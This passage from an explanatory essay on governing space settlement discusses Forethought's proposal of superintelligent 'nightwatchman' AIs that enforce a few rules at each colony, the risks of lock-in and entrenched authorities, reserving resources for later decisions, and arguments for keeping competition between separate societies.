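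Rules like these suit dangers from a few identifiable projects, such as an unsafe race to build superintelligence. They would also protect against the unilateralist's curse, where one overconfident actor imposes a risk on everyone. They would do much less about slow selection, because a group that grew faster than its neighbours wouldn't be breaking any rule against dangerous weapons.

Forethought has proposed an equivalent for space, in which every probe leaving the solar system would carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI, to enforce a short list of rules at the destination. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and property and enforces contracts. Colonists could govern themselves as they liked, but couldn't seize other people's resources, cause astronomical amounts of suffering or do anything that might destroy the universe.

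The nightwatchman would have to stay more powerful than anything else in the colony. It would monitor large industrial sites and the creation of new superintelligent systems, and it would let a new probe leave only with another nightwatchman on board. It could also block probes that broke rules against wasteful racing. Enforcement has to be local, because news of a crime might not reach distant galaxies for millions of years.

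The proposal would make unclaimed stars more like property, which would remove much of the reason to race. People would also have fewer decisions to make before leaving, because they would need to settle the rules in advance but could decide later what to do with each star. Forethought suggests delaying the first launches until people have had enough time to reflect on those rules and are close to the limits of technology.

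The nightwatchman would protect the resources, but competition within each colony would continue. If colonists bred or copied themselves until nobody had a surplus, their descendants, who were supposed to decide how to use those resources, might no longer care about the choices the founders had postponed.

The enforcement would also have to be almost perfect. Suppose settlers reach a billion galaxies with a million inhabited systems in each. If one nightwatchman in a trillion failed, a thousand systems would be free of control. The failure rate would have to be one in a hundred quadrillion to reduce the expected number of failures to 0.01. Identical nightwatchmen could all share one fatal flaw, while using many different designs would raise the chance that at least one was faulty.

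Forethought acknowledges that the proposal is a lock-in event. Rules that were too hard to change could block moral progress, but someone could rewrite them for bad purposes if they were too easy to change. Votes could update the rules for a while, but messages would eventually stop reaching the most distant settlements. Forethought says it would probably oppose the proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

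A short list can also raise difficult questions. The space governance supplement to *AI 2040* concedes that superintelligent AI might have to reflect for some time to find the exact limits of bans on torture and slavery, for instance to determine which experiences count as negative. Some of this philosophical work would therefore have to come before the first launch.

### Expiry dates and reserved shares

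Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once settlers had reached every available star and the galaxies had drifted out of contact. By then there would be nothing left to race for, and a disaster in one galaxy could not spread to the others. Most of the people who will ever live might come after that, so only a small fraction would live under surveillance. The main drawback is that nobody could then stop a distant civilization from causing enormous suffering.

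Earlier expiry dates are riskier. If governments banned launches for 50 years without deciding who would own the stars, every group could spend those years building ships and leave as soon as the ban expired. The ban would delay the race without weakening anyone's reason to join it. It would be much more useful if the parties used the time to agree on how to divide the stars.

A temporary authority may also refuse to leave, so its expiry date is only credible if someone else can enforce it. MacAskill calls one version of this refusal "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. After 16 such extensions, each twice as long as the last, it would have ruled for more than 1.3 million years. If each extension had a 95% chance of success, the government would have a 44% chance of getting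 that far.

Another possibility is to reserve part of the universe's resources for a later decision. Forethought mentions setting resources aside for impartial moral purposes and suggests that taxes might be the best way to fund this, but does not work out a scheme. The outcome would depend on who held the reserve. If everyone agreed to leave a tenth of the stars empty, the first to break the agreement could take them. Trustees who occupied those stars, defended them and invested what they produced could keep up with other owners and choose a purpose later.

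The trustees would still need instructions, and a rival might try to corrupt them. They would also have to resist, possibly for millions of years, the temptation to keep the reserve for themselves. All of these ideas are at an early stage. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, a companion to MacAskill's essay, describes its proposals as only potential actions for now.

### The case for leaving competition in place

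The economist Bryan Caplan regards a totalitarian world state as the worst threat to human freedom. With no other countries for comparison, neither its rulers nor their subjects would have a foreign example of a better life. The rulers could let the economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone. They could protect themselves by avoiding all change, which is easier than working out which changes threaten them. Forethought cites Caplan's related argument that richer and happier societies abroad led members of the Soviet Communist Party to lose faith in their own system.

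On this view, competition preserves options. Separate societies can try different ways of living, and people can copy the successful ones or escape the bad ones. *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty* warns that settlers in space would depend so heavily on safety rules that even the laws protecting their freedom could become a form of despotism. *Liberty and the Limits to the Extraterrestrial State* (Cockell, 2009) recommends creating many institutions that encourage competition. Both works are about life in dangerous, enclosed settlements, so they support competition within a colony more than an interstellar race.

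An intensely competitive future might also be better than its critics expect. Carlsmith points out that even agents with locust-like values would have to build spacecraft, solve new problems and keep learning. If any sufficiently sophisticated mind is conscious, their world would contain much consciousness, and it might be as varied as an ecosystem. He leaves open whether such a future would be good, but thinks the chance of a terrible outcome is too high to allow unlimited competition.

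Whether separate societies are safer depends on how far their mistakes spread. Suppose each society has an independent 10% chance of falling into permanent tyranny. Under a single world government, there would be a 10% chance that everyone loses their freedom, whereas the chance that ten separate societies would all fall is one in ten billion. Now suppose the 10% is each society's chance of causing a disaster that kills everyone. The risk would then be 10% with a single world government and 65% with ten separate societies.

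The advantage of separate societies also lasts only as long as they remain separate. If tyrannies were better at conquest, the first one might absorb the other nine. For competition to keep options open, defenders therefore need some advantage too, or an agreement must protect the weaker societies from the stronger.
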